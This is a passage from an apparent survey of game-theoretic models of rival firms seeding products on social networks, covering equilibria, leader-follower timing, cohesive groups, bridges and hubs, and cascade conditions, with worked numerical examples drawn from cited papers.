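No limit below 2 is possible, as an example that Goyal and colleagues don't discuss shows. Suppose a network has ten separate stars of equal size and few other people. Red seeds all ten centres, and Blue uses its only seed to contest one of them. Red expects to win 9.5 stars and Blue half a star, and neither can do better by moving. Red wins 19 times as much as Blue with ten times the budget, so the multiplier is 1.9. With K stars and K Red seeds, the multiplier is 2 − 1/K, which approaches 2 as K grows. Blue does badly because there are too few centres for each seed to have its own. With eleven stars, each seed would win a whole star and the multiplier would be 1.

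The bound also holds if the smaller firm randomises, provided the larger one does not. Goyal and colleagues extend it to games where both firms randomise, but only under further conditions, such as when switching is linear and the larger budget is a whole multiple of the smaller one. With more than two firms, the bound applies to every pair.

### When the small firm gets squeezed out

A slightly polarising selection function is enough to remove the limit, even with linear switching. Goyal and colleagues again use a layered network, but here each layer applies the selection function again.

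Suppose the top layer has four people, the next two have 1,000 each and the last has a million. A hub outside these layers has 2,000 followers. Red puts its three seeds in the top layer, and Blue puts its only seed on the hub. Three quarters of every layer then adopts Red, including 750,000 people in the last.

If Blue took the empty place in the top layer, its odds against Red there would be 1 to 3. With s = 2, each layer squares the odds, to 1 to 9, then 1 to 81, then 1 to 6,561, so Blue would win only about 150 of the million. Contesting one of Red's places would be better, but would still win Blue only about 1,500 on average. Blue therefore stays on its hub, and Red wins 375 times as many people with three times the budget, a multiplier of about 125. With more layers, an even smaller hub is enough to keep Blue away, so the multiplier has no upper limit. The same holds for any s above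 1, although the network needs more layers when s is close to 1.

If switching is convex enough, the multiplier has no upper limit, whatever the selection function. Suppose people adopt only when all their in-neighbours have, and Red has ten seeds while Blue has one. Ten people form a chain that leads to a large crowd. The first person is influenced by Blue's seed and a Red seed, and each later person by the previous one and another Red seed. At best for Blue, each person on the chain has one Red and one Blue in-neighbour and chooses Blue with probability 1/2, so Blue's product reaches the crowd with probability 1/1,024.

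Blue would rather seed the end of the chain directly. To prevent this, Goyal and colleagues make more than 1,024 copies of the chain and its crowd, all fed by the same eleven seeds. If Blue moved its seed to one copy, the spread would stop in all the others. Red wins 1,023 times as many people as Blue with ten times as many seeds, so the multiplier is about 102. Position matters more than budget here. If Blue had 100 seeds, all feeding the start of a longer chain, its product would still have to get past Red's ten, and it would win only one crowd in 1,024 on average.

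All these results take the budgets as given. *New Models for Competitive Contagion* (Draief, Heidari and Kearns, 2014) also lets the firms decide how many seeds to buy, at a fixed price each. For almost any local adoption rule, both the multiplier and the price of anarchy are then unbounded on some family of networks. The guarantee for concave switching and linear selection therefore depends on the firms not choosing their own budgets.

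### When one product is better

In the fixed-threshold game of Tzoumas and colleagues, if two firms have equal budgets, the one with the better product never does worse than its rival at a pure equilibrium. This isn't guaranteed when budgets differ, because a firm with one seed can't copy a rival's ten.

With a third firm, copying can fail even when budgets are equal. A smaller network than Tzoumas and colleagues' own example, with one seed per firm, shows why. Red has the best product, Blue the next best and Green the worst. A crowd of 100 adopts a product only when two gatekeepers both have it, and three hubs matter:

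- Hub B converts one gatekeeper at step 1 and the other at step 3, through two intermediaries.
- Hub C converts three followers and an assistant at step 1. If the hub and the assistant both have the same product, they convert the second gatekeeper at step 2.
- Hub A converts five followers and the same assistant at step 1.

Suppose Red seeds A, Blue seeds B and Green seeds C. Red wins the tie for the assistant, so Green can't convert the second gatekeeper, and Blue's product reaches the crowd. Red wins 7 people, Blue 105 and Green 4.

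Red could take B from Blue by moving its seed there from A. But Green would then win the assistant and, one step later, the second gatekeeper, so the crowd would never adopt and Red would win only 4 people. Red's seed on A protects Blue's route to the crowd, and Red can't use that route without leaving A. Neither Blue nor Green can gain by moving, so the original placement is an equilibrium.

If Red and Green have the same owner, the owner should withdraw Green. The owner can then safely seed B with Red and win 105 people with that one seed, compared with the 11 that the two products won together. Blue's best reply is to seed A, which wins 7. Tzoumas and colleagues compare this with an airline merger, and leave open the general question of when a firm should merge with a rival or split itself into several.

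### Paying for quality

In Tzoumas and colleagues' game, a firm can't change the quality of its product. In *Competitive Diffusion in Social Networks* (Fazeli, Ajorlou and Jadbabaie, 2015), two firms divide their budgets between quality and seeding. The model has no thresholds, and adoption isn't permanent. In every period, each person divides one unit of consumption between the two products, choosing the split that suits them best given what their neighbours consumed in the previous period. A firm seeds a person with a free offer, which shifts that person's initial consumption by up to half a unit.

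A firm's payoff is its total consumption over time, with later periods counting for less. For Red it works out as

constant + Σ vᵢ(Rᵢ − Bᵢ) + λ(q_R − q_B)/(q_R + q_B).

Here Rᵢ and Bᵢ are the amounts of seeding person i gets from each firm, q_R and q_B are the qualities, and λ is a positive constant. The centrality vᵢ measures how much a change in person i's initial consumption affects everyone's later consumption.

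Blue's seeds reduce Red's payoff by the same amount wherever Red places its own. Red therefore has no reason to follow Blue or avoid it, and seeds people in order of centrality. Best responses don't cycle as they do in threshold models, and the game has a single equilibrium, in pure strategies.

The firms still compete over quality. For a given level of Red's quality, a small improvement is worth most to Red when Blue's quality is the same, and changes the last term very little when Blue is far ahead or far behind. Fazeli and colleagues therefore find that a firm spends least on seeding when its rival's budget equals its own, and more as the gap widens in either direction. The firm with the larger budget never spends less than its rival on either seeding or quality.

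The network also affects how firms divide their budgets between seeding and quality. In one numerical example, the network has 15 people, each firm has a budget of 2, and a unit of seeding costs the same as a unit of quality.

| Network | Spent on seeding | Spent on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced, with everyone equally central | 0.125 | 1.875 |
| Star | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Three equal hubs | 1.0625 | 0.9375 |

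The hub of a star network is as central as a person can be, but each firm can seed that person only up to half a unit, and nobody else is worth seeding. A network with three hubs has more people worth seeding.

An established firm may be able to improve its product only slightly. For this case, Fazeli, Ajorlou and Jadbabaie (2014), in *Optimal Budget Allocation in Social Networks*, derive a cutoff rule: Red should seed a person rather than improve its product if that person's centrality exceeds

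2λ × (c_s/c_q) × q_B/(q_R + q_B)²,

where c_s and c_q are the unit costs of seeding and quality. The cutoff depends on the quality of Blue's existing product but not on how Blue spends its new budget, so each firm can decide without predicting the other's choice.

### Advertising that never stops

Firms sometimes have a reason to avoid each other's targets even when adoption isn't permanent. *Competitive Targeted Advertising over Networks* (Bimpikis, Ozdaglar and Yildiz) studies brand awareness, defined as the share of messages a person has received that favour a brand. In each period, a message comes from a friend with probability α and from advertising otherwise. Friends mention each brand with a probability equal to their own awareness of it. Some messages favour the status quo, such as an older brand, rather than either firm.

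There is no threshold here, and firms can divide their budgets as finely as they like. If Red spends x on a person and Blue spends y, an advertising message to that person favours Red with probability

h(x, y) = x^s/(x^s + y^s + δ),

where δ is a positive constant that represents the status quo. In the long run, Red's average awareness is a weighted sum of these probabilities, with weights proportional to each person's centrality. What people thought of the brands at the start makes no difference.

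When s is at most 1, returns to advertising diminish from the first unit, and both firms divide their budgets in the same way at every pure equilibrium. When s is above 1, a firm gains by concentrating its spending. In that case, if enough people are nearly as central as the most central person, the only pure equilibria are ones in which the firms target people differently.

Bimpikis and colleagues give an example with 11 people and two hubs, whose centralities are 4.96 and 4.26. Each firm has a budget of 1, with s = 2, δ = 1 and α = 1/2. A firm that has a hub to itself wins half the advertising messages there, and a firm that shares one wins a third. If Red spends its whole budget on the first hub and Blue does the same on the second, average awareness is 11.3 per cent for Red and 9.7 per cent for Blue. Blue would do worse by moving to Red's hub, because a third of 4.96 is about 1.65, while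 half of 4.26 is 2.13.

The game also has a symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which each firm picks the first hub with probability 0.69. The firms then choose the same hub 57 per cent of the time, and each averages only 8.7 per cent awareness. Both would prefer to target different hubs, even the firm left with the weaker one. They can both gain because they gain at the expense of the status quo, whereas in the game between quality and seeding, whatever one firm gains the other loses.

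When Red targets a more central hub than Blue, it wins more awareness with the same budget. Blue stays on the weaker hub as long as Red's is at most 1.5 times as central, so Red can win up to 1.5 times as much awareness in this kind of equilibrium. Bimpikis and colleagues show that some large networks allow a ratio of at least 1.5 whenever s is at least 3/2 and δ = 1.

When rival firms choose how much to spend as well as where, they spend more than they would if they acted together, and the excess grows with the centrality of the people they target. Suppose s = δ = 1 and only one person is worth advertising to. If winning all of that person's advertising messages is worth 9 times the cost of a unit of advertising, two firms acting together would spend 1 unit each, while rivals would spend about 2.2 each. If it is worth 100 times the cost, the figures are 4.5 and about 25. Rivals spend more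 because each counts the messages it takes from the other as a gain, although they add nothing to the combined awareness of the two brands.

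## Moving first or second

Rivals often enter a market one after the other. The leader seeds first, and the follower sees the leader's seeds before choosing its own. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed such markets in 1934.

If Red moves first and chooses the seed set R, Blue replies with its best response, b(R). Red therefore has to predict Blue's reply to every seed set within Red's budget and choose the one that gives Red the largest spread after that reply. This game always has a solution in pure strategies, even on networks where simultaneous play has no pure equilibrium, because each firm moves only once and best replies cannot cycle. If Blue has several equally good replies, Red's spread can depend on which one Blue picks.

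### The three-node line in both orders

On the three-node line, n2 copies n1, n3 copies n2, and Red wins every tie. Suppose Red moves first. If it seeds n1, Blue replies by seeding n2, and if it seeds n3, Blue replies by seeding n1. Red wins one person in both cases. If Red seeds n2, Blue can win one person by seeding either n1 or n3. Red then wins two people if Blue picks n1 and one if Blue picks n3, so n2 is never worse for Red than the other choices and may be better.

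If Blue moves first, it avoids n1 and n2, because Red would copy its choice and Blue would win nobody. Blue therefore seeds n3, Red responds by seeding n1, and Red wins two people to Blue's one. If they move simultaneously, Red can expect to win 1.5 people and Blue 1. So Red prefers following to moving simultaneously, and Blue is never worse off following.

The leader is at a disadvantage here because its rival sees the actual seed. Suppose Red instead announces a lottery, with probabilities of 0.3 for n1, 0.5 for n2 and 0.2 for n3, and Blue must reply before the draw. Blue expects 0.9 from n1 and 0.8 from either of the others, so it seeds n1, and Red expects 2.1. Blue can similarly announce a lottery, with probabilities of 0.45 for n2 and 0.55 for n3, and Red's best reply is then n1.

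| Order of moves | Red's spread | Blue's spread |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1.5 | 1 |
| Red leads, Blue sees the seed | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |
| Blue leads, Red sees the seed | 2 | 1 |
| Red leads, Blue sees only the lottery | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Blue leads, Red sees only the lottery | 1.55 | 1.45 |

A firm would find it hard to make such an announcement credible, because once Blue has seeded n1, Red would rather seed n1 for certain and win all three people.

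### When moving second pays

The follower's advantage can be very large. Suppose 100 people form a one-way ring in which each copies the person before. Wherever the leader places its one seed, the follower seeds the next person and wins 99 people. If they moved simultaneously, with a fair coin deciding who gets a person both chose to seed, each would expect to win 50. Every edge has weight 1, so the example works under all the random-threshold rules as well as with fixed thresholds.

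Moving first is safer when the simultaneous game has a pure equilibrium. The leader can choose its seeds from that equilibrium, to which the follower's equilibrium seeds are a best reply. The leader can therefore do at least as well as in that equilibrium, unless the follower picks a different, equally good reply that hurts the leader. In the advertising example of Bimpikis and colleagues, the leader can take the better of the two hubs and leave the other to the follower.

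Taking turns can also help both firms. In Goyal and colleagues' example with groups of 10 and 100 people, convex switching can keep both firms in the small group when they move at the same time. If one firm moves first and seeds the large group, the other has a reason to seed it too, and each wins 50 people. On the four-node line, where a fair coin decides who gets a node that both firms seed, the leader can seed node 3, and the follower's best reply is node 1. Each firm then wins two people, compared with 1.6 in the mixed equilibrium.

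### Two-way friendships

The ring example depends on one-way influence, but a follower can also win when friendships run both ways. *Advantage in the discrete Voronoi game* (Gerbner, Mészáros and colleagues, 2013) studies a game in which two players take turns claiming people as seeds for a fixed number of rounds. Everyone else then goes to the player with the nearest seed, with ties shared equally.

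A star favours the leader, who seeds the centre and leaves the follower with only the people the follower seeds. With 99 people around the centre and ten rounds, the leader wins 90 per cent of the network. The smallest network that Gerbner and colleagues know of where the follower wins a one-round game has nine people. Six form a ring, and three of them, alternating around the ring, each have one extra friend outside it. If the leader seeds a ring member with an extra friend, the follower seeds the person directly opposite. If the leader seeds a ring member without one, the follower seeds a neighbour on the ring. The follower wins five people to four in both cases.

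On other networks the follower wins almost everyone. One example is a triangular grid with a large crowd attached to each corner. Wherever the leader goes, the follower can choose a point slightly farther from one corner and slightly nearer to the other two, and so win two of the three crowds. Gerbner and colleagues build the same kind of grid in more dimensions. Each point has d non-negative whole-number coordinates that add up to d², and the distance to a corner falls as the matching coordinate rises. The leader's largest coordinate is at least d, so the follower can choose a point where that coordinate is d − 1 lower and each of the others is 1 higher. The follower is then nearer than the leader to every corner but one, so with ten corners it wins nine of the ten crowds.

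If the network is a tree, the leader can secure at least half the people in a one-round game. Every tree has a central person whose removal leaves no branch with more than half the people. If the leader seeds that person, the follower can win people in only one branch. The leader can secure more than a third of the people with two rounds, and at least a quarter with any number of rounds.

The one-quarter figure comes from a general theorem. If the leader's share under best play is v in a one-round game, its share with more rounds lies between v/2 and (1 + v)/2. Extra rounds can therefore reduce the leader's share, but by no more than half.

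The one-round results above also hold with fixed thresholds if one adopting friend is always enough to convert somebody. The tie rule doesn't affect these results, because the people whose adoption determines each one are strictly nearer to one seed than to the other. If everybody needs two adopting friends, one seed per player converts nobody and the order of moves hardly matters. The results don't carry over to random thresholds in general, since an adopting friend may then fail to convert somebody.

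### The follower's problem

In *Maximizing Influence in a Competitive Social Network*, Carnes, Nagarajan and colleagues (2007) study the problem facing a company that knows its rival's seeds and hides its own plans until launch. They propose two cascade rules, both of which start by drawing live edges at random. Under the distance-based rule, a person picks one of the nearest seeds at random and adopts its product. Under the wave propagation rule, the person copies a random neighbour among those one step nearer to the seeds.

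Suppose someone has two neighbours, one of whom is next to two Red seeds and the other next to one Blue seed. The person becomes Red with probability 2/3 under the distance-based rule and 1/2 under wave propagation.

Finding the follower's best seeds is NP-hard under both rules, but the greedy algorithm achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible spread, apart from a small simulation error. A version that compares gain per unit of cost extends this guarantee to cases where some people cost more to seed than others. The basic guarantee also holds in threshold models when the newest adopters decide which product a person picks, but not under the weight-proportional or separated-threshold rules.

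Carnes and colleagues tested how much the follower gains on a co-authorship network of 8,392 physicists, where each link was live with probability 0.1. The leader chose 100 seeds without expecting a rival, and the follower then chose up to 100 with a greedy algorithm. The leader kept the larger share when it had picked the best-connected people, even if the follower used all 100 seeds. When the leader had picked the most central people or used the single-planner greedy algorithm, the follower overtook it with considerably fewer than 100.

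The greedy leader did worst of the three once the follower had enough seeds, although greedy seeding works best without a rival. The follower's first seed won it more than 90 people against the greedy leader, but only a little over 10 against the leader with well-connected seeds. Carnes and colleagues explain that greedy seeds are chosen as if there were no competition, so they aren't chosen to withstand an unexpected rival. These simulations used a cascade model on one network, so they don't establish that well-connected seeds are also safer under threshold rules.

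A follower may care more about beating the leader than about its own spread. Shirazipourazad, Bogard and colleagues, in *Influence Propagation in Adversarial Setting*, look for the smallest seed set that gives the follower more adopters than the leader within a set number of steps. Taking a person from the leader improves the follower's margin by two, and winning a new person improves it by one, so a seed that takes six people from the leader is worth more than one that wins ten new people.

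The problem is NP-hard under both rules from Carnes and colleagues, and Shirazipourazad and colleagues give an approximation algorithm for it. On collaboration networks, a follower using this algorithm easily beat leaders who had chosen well-connected or central people, and needed fewer seeds than a follower who greedily maximised its own spread. Well-connected seeds held up best among the methods that Carnes and colleagues compared, but they aren't safe against a follower who chooses seeds to finish ahead of the leader.

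### The leader's problem

The leader's problem is at least as hard as the single planner's, which is the special case where the follower has no seeds. So with fixed thresholds, no fast algorithm can guarantee the leader a useful fraction of its best spread unless P = NP. Without thresholds, when two rumours simply pass from person to person, finding the best seeds is still NP-complete for both players, even in a very restricted model. Finding an approximately best choice for the leader is also NP-complete.

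Diminishing returns can also fail for the leader where they hold for the follower. On the one-way ring of 100 people, suppose the follower has one seed. A leader with one seed wins only one person, but adding a second seed on the opposite side raises the total to 51, since the follower can take over only one half of the ring. The second seed adds 50 times as many people as the first. This is true even when the newest adopters decide, so the greedy guarantee that covers the follower in that model doesn't cover the leader.

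Bharathi, Kempe and Salek studied both first and last movers in 2007, using a model that, as Shirazipourazad and colleagues note, generalises the independent cascade. They showed that the last player to move can achieve at least a fraction 1 − 1/e of the spread from its best response. They also discussed strategies for a first mover who expects a rival to play a best response. Their polynomial-time algorithm for trees can get as close as desired to the best spread, but only for a player with no rival. That result also holds for linear thresholds on one-way trees, where each person has at most one in-neighbour, so the linear threshold and independent cascade models coincide.

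*Influence Maximization With Deactivation In Social Networks* (2019) studies a leader's problem under linear thresholds. The follower has no product of its own and tries to reduce the leader's spread by deactivating some of the people who have adopted. The method estimates the follower's best reply by averaging over sampled thresholds, and searches for good leader seeds with simulated annealing and tabu search, neither of which guarantees a good answer. Solving the follower's problem again for each candidate seed set is slow, so the paper suggests estimating the reply with a faster heuristic, which would let the leader test more sets.

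### The cost of competition when firms take turns

Bharathi, Kempe and Salek also proved that competition reduces total spread by at most a factor of 2 in their simultaneous game. The same limit holds for the threshold models that are valid utility games, but not for fixed thresholds.

Firms that take turns need a separate argument, because the leader can't change its seeds and assume the follower will stay put. A weaker bound follows from the conditions for a valid utility game if the firms have equal budgets. Let Red lead with R, and let R* and B* be the seeds that together give the largest total, OPT. Blue could have chosen either R* or B*, so

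2 × Blue's spread ≥ σ(R ∪ R*) + σ(R ∪ B*) − 2σ(R) ≥ OPT − σ(R).

The first inequality holds because Blue wins at least what it adds to the total, and the second follows from submodularity. Blue's spread and σ(R) are each no larger than the actual total, so the total is at least OPT/3, however badly the leader chooses. If the follower achieves only the 63 per cent that the greedy algorithm guarantees, the total is at least about 24 per cent of OPT.

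### Campaigns in several rounds

Researchers have found equilibria for repeated campaigns mainly in models where opinions vary by degree and people can change their minds. In *Online and Offline Dynamic Influence Maximization Games Over Social Networks* (Bastopcu, Etesami and Başar, 2023), each player spreads one budget over K campaigns. Each campaign starts with a new draw of opinions. The players spend money on individuals, who then average their opinions with their neighbours'.

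With a single player who knows all the draws in advance, the best amount to spend on a person is

√(v(1 − x)/θ) − 1,

or zero if this is negative, up to a spending cap. Here v is the person's influence on the final opinions, x is their current support for the player, and θ is set so that total spending matches the budget. If θ = 1 and v = 4, the player spends 1 on somebody with no support for it and nothing on somebody who already supports it three quarters of the way.

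When several players know all the draws, the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and two players can find it by repeatedly playing best responses to each other. If two players see each draw only as it happens and both use Bastopcu and colleagues' learning algorithm, they approach an equilibrium. The most either could gain by deviating, averaged over the campaigns, shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of campaigns.

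Timing also matters within a campaign. *Optimal Multiphase Investment Strategies for Influencing Opinions in a Social Network* derives equilibrium spending for two camps over two phases and calculates how much a camp loses by planning only one phase at a time. In its simulations, camps need to spend more in the first phase on people who hold strongly to their initial views, because the first phase shapes the views those people bring to the second.

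Firms can also compete again in each period. In *Competitive Propagation* (2016), companies divide a seeding budget among individuals at every step. If they play the equilibrium each time, adoption probabilities converge to values that depend on both the network and the budgets. *Competitive One-Step-Ahead Control of Friedkin--Johnsen Networks* (2026) studies a game in which players plan one step ahead and people partly keep their original opinions. The game has a potential function and a unique equilibrium, and two players who adjust at the same time always converge to that equilibrium.

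These results don't carry over to threshold seeding, where adoption is permanent. If two rivals place seeds one at a time and see every earlier move, working backwards from the last move still gives a solution in which neither randomises. But with ten seeds each on a network of 1,000 people, there are about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of moves, too many to check one by one.

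## How clusters, bridges and hubs change the outcome

A seed is valuable only for the people its product can reach from it. In a threshold model, a close-knit group can remain unreached no matter how many seeds surround it, and a single tie or well-connected person can determine which rival's product spreads further.

### Groups that outside seeds can't enter

Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, studied people who choose between two actions and do best to pick the first when at least a share q of their neighbours have picked it. He called a group p-cohesive if every member has at least a share p of their neighbours inside it. Suppose everyone has a threshold of q and incoming weights that sum to 1, and each member of a group gets more than 1 − q of that weight from other members. A product that starts outside the group can't enter it. The first member to adopt would need a weight of at least q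 from existing adopters, but those adopters would all be outside the group, where the member's in-neighbours have a combined weight below q.

If people count each product's adopters separately, the argument applies to each product, so Red needs a seed of its own inside such a group to win anyone there, even if Blue has seeds there. If people count both products' adopters together, Blue's seeds can help Red win members, because someone in the group may reach the threshold through a Blue friend inside and a Red friend outside, and then pick Red.

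With one product, only cohesive groups can stop the spread. Once it stops, everyone left has less than q of their weight on adopters, so these people form a blocking group. With two rival products, looser groups can also stay out, because a person may have almost q of their weight on Red adopters and almost q on Blue adopters and still adopt neither. Members of such a group may have only slightly more than 1 − 2q of their weight inside it. At a threshold of 1/4, people with 60 per cent of their weight inside the group, 20 per cent on Red adopters and 20 per cent on Blue adopters stay out. They would have adopted if all the outsiders had the same product.

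Morris defined the contagion threshold of an infinite network as the largest q at which a finite set of first adopters can spread adoption to everyone, and proved that it is never above 1/2. When q is above 1/2, each new adopter has more ties to earlier adopters than to everyone else, so each adoption reduces the number of ties between adopters and non-adopters. That number starts out finite, so the spread must stop. His model lets adopters switch back, but he shows that the threshold is the same if they never do.

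Clustering alone doesn't make a network hard to enter. If people stand in a line and each knows the r nearest people on either side, many of a person's friends know each other, yet the contagion threshold is 1/2 for every r. The threshold falls to 1/6 if the line is made up of groups of five, and each person has six friends, four in their own group and one in each neighbouring group. It is lower because the next person the spread could reach has only one friend in six who has already adopted, compared with half their friends in the first line.

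### Two cliques and one tie

One friendship, between person a on the left and person b on the right, links two groups of five people. Within each group, everybody knows everybody, so a and b have five friends each and the other eight people have four. Everyone gives equal weight to each friend. Red and Blue have one seed each, and thresholds are fixed. A person adopts a product only if enough of their friends have adopted that same product. A fair coin settles ties and decides who gets a seed that both choose.

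At a threshold of 1/4, an ordinary member adopts after one friend has, but a and b each need two. Both get 4/5 of their weight from their own clique, which is more than the 3/4 needed to block adoption from outside, so adoption can't spread from one clique to the other. A firm that seeds any member of a clique wins all five if its rival seeds the other clique. One seed in each clique is therefore an equilibrium wherever the seeds are, because a firm that moved to its rival's clique could win at most four people. If both firms start in the same clique, either gains by moving to the empty one.

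At a threshold of 1/5, one adopting friend is enough to make anyone adopt, so a product can spread across the tie. The table gives Red's expected spread when Red's seed is on the left and Blue's is on the right.

| | Blue on b | Blue on an ordinary member |
|---|---|---|
| Red on a | 5 | 5.5 |
| Red on an ordinary member | 4.5 | 5 |

If the firms seed ordinary members of different cliques, each wins its own clique. Red then gains by moving to a, because its product reaches b at the same step as Blue's and wins b half the time. Blue gains by moving to b for the same reason. Seeds on a and b are an equilibrium because Red can't improve on the 5 it expects at a. With Blue at b, it would expect 4.5 from an ordinary member on the left, 2.5 from one on the right and 5 from sharing b. Both firms seeding the same end of the tie is also an equilibrium, with an expected 5 each, but no placement that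 uses an ordinary member is stable. Lowering the threshold from 1/4 to 1/5 therefore makes the ends of the tie the only positions used in equilibrium, whereas all ten positions were equally good before.

A tie too weak to spread a product by itself can still matter when firms have more seeds. Suppose the threshold rises to 1/3, so that everybody needs two adopting friends, and each firm has two seeds to place on different people. If Red seeds two ordinary members on the left and Blue two on the right, each wins five people. But Red can do better by moving one seed to b. Person a then has two Red friends, b and the remaining Red seed, and adopts Red. The rest of the left clique follows, so Red wins six people and Blue wins four.

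Although the firms have equal budgets and the rules treat them alike, this outcome is an equilibrium because no other pair of seeds would win Blue more than four. Blue could have prevented it by holding b from the start. If each firm puts one of its two seeds on its own end of the tie, the five-all split is stable.

Random thresholds make it easier for a product to enter a clique from outside, but they don't remove the barrier. In the linear model where the newest adopters decide which product a person picks, Red can enter the right clique from outside only if b's live edge comes from a, which happens with probability 1/5.

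Morris's results also indicate that such a division would last even if people could change products. He shows that two conventions can coexist when one side is q-cohesive and the other is (1 − q)-cohesive. The two cliques meet this condition because q is 1/2 for equally good products and each clique is 4/5-cohesive.

### When a small seed can start a large cascade

Real networks rarely divide so neatly, and researchers often start with random ones. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, asked when a single adopter can set off a cascade that reaches a sizeable share of a very large network. His model has one product, and each person has a fixed threshold, the share of their friends who must adopt before they do.

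On a large, sparse random network, a lone seed's friends rarely know one another, so at first nobody has more than one adopting friend. The product can spread only through people who adopt after a single friend has. Watts calls these people vulnerable. A person with k friends is vulnerable if their threshold is at most 1/k.

Let p_k be the share of people with k friends, ρ_k the chance that such a person is vulnerable, and z the average number of friends. Following a random tie leads to a person with k friends with probability k·p_k/z, because people with more friends are at the end of more ties. If that person is vulnerable, the product can continue along k − 1 other ties. Each step therefore leads to more than one further step on average when

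Σ k(k − 1) ρ_k p_k > z.

When this cascade condition holds, the vulnerable people form a connected cluster that contains a fixed share of the network, even if the network is infinite. If a seed touches that cluster, adoption spreads through all of it. People who need several adopting friends can then follow, and in Watts's simulations almost everyone connected to the cluster adopted.

Extra friends give a product more routes to spread, but each one is a smaller share of a person's friends. If every threshold is 0.18, people with up to five friends are vulnerable. In a network with random ties, the cascade condition holds only when people have between just over 1 and about 5.8 friends on average. Cascades come in all sizes near the lower limit. Near the upper limit, almost every seed fails, but the rare one that succeeds reaches nearly everyone. In simulations with 1,000 people and an average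 of 6.14 friends, one trial in 1,000 produced a global cascade, and it reached everyone.

Communities matter less in sparse random networks than in the two-clique example. *Impact of Community Structure on Cascades* (2016) finds that, with few seeds, these networks have the same contagion threshold with or without communities. This is probably because a group can block a product only if every member has a large enough share of their friends inside it. In a random community, some people have only two friends, one inside and one outside, and a product can enter through them.

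A firm with the budget for many seeds can sometimes succeed where a single seed would fail. According to *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009), total cascades are possible outside the range where one seed can trigger them, but the number of seeds must grow with the size of the network.

### Two rivals and the same hub

A hub makes a good first adopter because it has many friends who might belong to the vulnerable cluster. It is a poor relay, since it seldom adopts after only one friend has. If the cluster contains a share S of the network, Watts gives the chance that a seed with k friends starts a global cascade as

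1 − (1 − S)^k.

With S = 0.01, a person with 50 friends succeeds about 39 per cent of the time and a person with five friends 5 per cent. With S = 0.3, those chances rise to almost 100 and 83 per cent. Near the limits of the cascade range, where S is small, the ratio of the best-connected person's chance of success to an average person's is roughly the ratio of their numbers of friends. That ratio is large if a few people have far more friends than everyone else, and modest on the dense random networks near the upper limit.

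Watts's model has no rivals, but the formula suggests when two firms would choose the same hub. Suppose the firms know how many friends people have but not who is vulnerable, S is 0.01, and a fair coin decides who gets a hub that both seed. If they share a hub who has 50 friends, each firm has about a 20 per cent chance of starting a global cascade. If the next-best person has 20 friends, a firm that moved there would have at most an 18 per cent chance, so both stay on the hub. If the next-best person has 40 friends, the chance is 33 per cent, and moving is better even if two cascades that start together each take half the network.

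A firm that knows the thresholds needs the hub less, because anybody next to the vulnerable cluster can start the same cascade. It then has to consider how quickly its product crosses the cluster compared with its rival's, which Watts's condition doesn't cover. If people count each product's adopters separately, two cascades may win fewer people together than one would alone. The number of friends each person has doesn't determine whether the rivals have a stable pair of seeds, since networks with nearly the same degrees can differ on that.

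### Hubs that came first

Under preferential attachment, newcomers join a network one at a time and tend to link to people who already have many links, so the earliest arrivals usually become hubs. *How Complex Contagions Spread Quickly in the Preferential Attachment Model* (2014) shows that when everyone needs k adopting friends, seeding the first few arrivals can spread the product to the entire network, provided each newcomer makes more than k links. But when k is 2 and newcomers always attach preferentially, random seeds almost surely fail if their number grows more slowly than √n, where n is the number of people (√n is 1,000 for a million people).

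Gao, Ghasemiesfeh and colleagues (2016), in *General Threshold Model for Social Cascades*, let thresholds vary from person to person. Each newcomer follows m earlier people, influence runs only from the followed to the follower, and the seeds are among the first arrivals. Let y be the chance that a new link leads to an adopter. The newcomer then adopts with probability

f(y) = Σ P(threshold = k) × P(at least k of the m links lead to adopters).

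The adopting share y tends to rise when f(y) is above y and fall when f(y) is below y. Gao and colleagues prove that when f has finitely many fixed points, where f(y) = y, the share settles at one of them. It has a positive chance of settling at each stable fixed point and never settles at an unstable one, from which small deviations grow.

For example, suppose each newcomer follows three people, and 95 per cent of newcomers adopt once two of them have, while 5 per cent never adopt. Then f(y) = 0.95(3y² − 2y³), which has stable points at 0 and about 0.94 and an unstable one at about 0.56. Eventually either nearly everybody or almost nobody adopts the product, with the tipping point at about 0.56.

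If people count each product separately, the same theorem implies that at most one of two rival products can survive, a case Gao and colleagues don't consider. A newcomer with three links can't have two to Red adopters and two to Blue ones, so Blue never takes a newcomer whom Red's adopters would have won. After the seeds are in place, each product therefore follows the one-product process, and its share ends near 0 or near 0.94. The two shares can't both be near 0.94. If the firms divide the early hubs evenly, both start below the tipping point and both will tend to die out. A firm therefore needs most of the hubs' influence, and a rival that can't win can still stop it by taking half the hubs.

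This reasoning depends on one-way influence. Gao and colleagues prove that a single product spreads further than its highest stable point when influence also runs from followers back to the people they follow, but a rival could use the same backward links. Their one-product predictions were fairly accurate on a co-authorship network and a network of web pages, where they inferred arrival order from the links. Predictions from random networks with the same degrees were much less accurate, so the order in which people joined mattered as well as how many links they had.

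### When people keep changing their minds

Three studies from 2025 simulate rivals on networks with different structures, but their models have no thresholds and let opinions keep changing. Their numerical results therefore don't apply to threshold seeding games, though some of their reasoning may.

In *Multiagent Social Influence* (Tumu, Vasile and colleagues, 2025), people repeatedly average their friends' opinions with the messages they get from the players. On 100 random networks of 100 people, the best plan the solver found spent most of the budget on the most central tenth of people and little on anyone else. That plan scored 0.500, compared with 0.423 for dividing the budget in proportion to centrality.

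Tumu and colleagues also tried cliques of five and three people joined through an intermediary. The optimised player spent most of its budget in the larger clique, the rest on the intermediary's contact in the smaller one, and nothing on the intermediary. Its two opponents chose at random, so this is a response to random play and not an equilibrium. The advice to avoid the bridge doesn't carry over to threshold models. In the two cliques of five, a seed at the end of the tie can permanently win over someone on the other side or keep a rival out, which no seed can do in a model where opinions average out.

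In *The Effect of Network Topology on the Equilibria of Influence-Opinion Games*, Bayiz, Amini and colleagues (2025) varied homophily, people's tendency to associate with those who think alike. In their game, an adversary first sends a message meant to shift opinions, and a defender who wants to preserve the status quo responds with another. Both messages spread from person to person and cancel out where they meet. People then move towards the message that reached them more strongly but keep some attachment to their original views. The chance that two people interact depends on how far apart their opinions are, so the network changes during the game.

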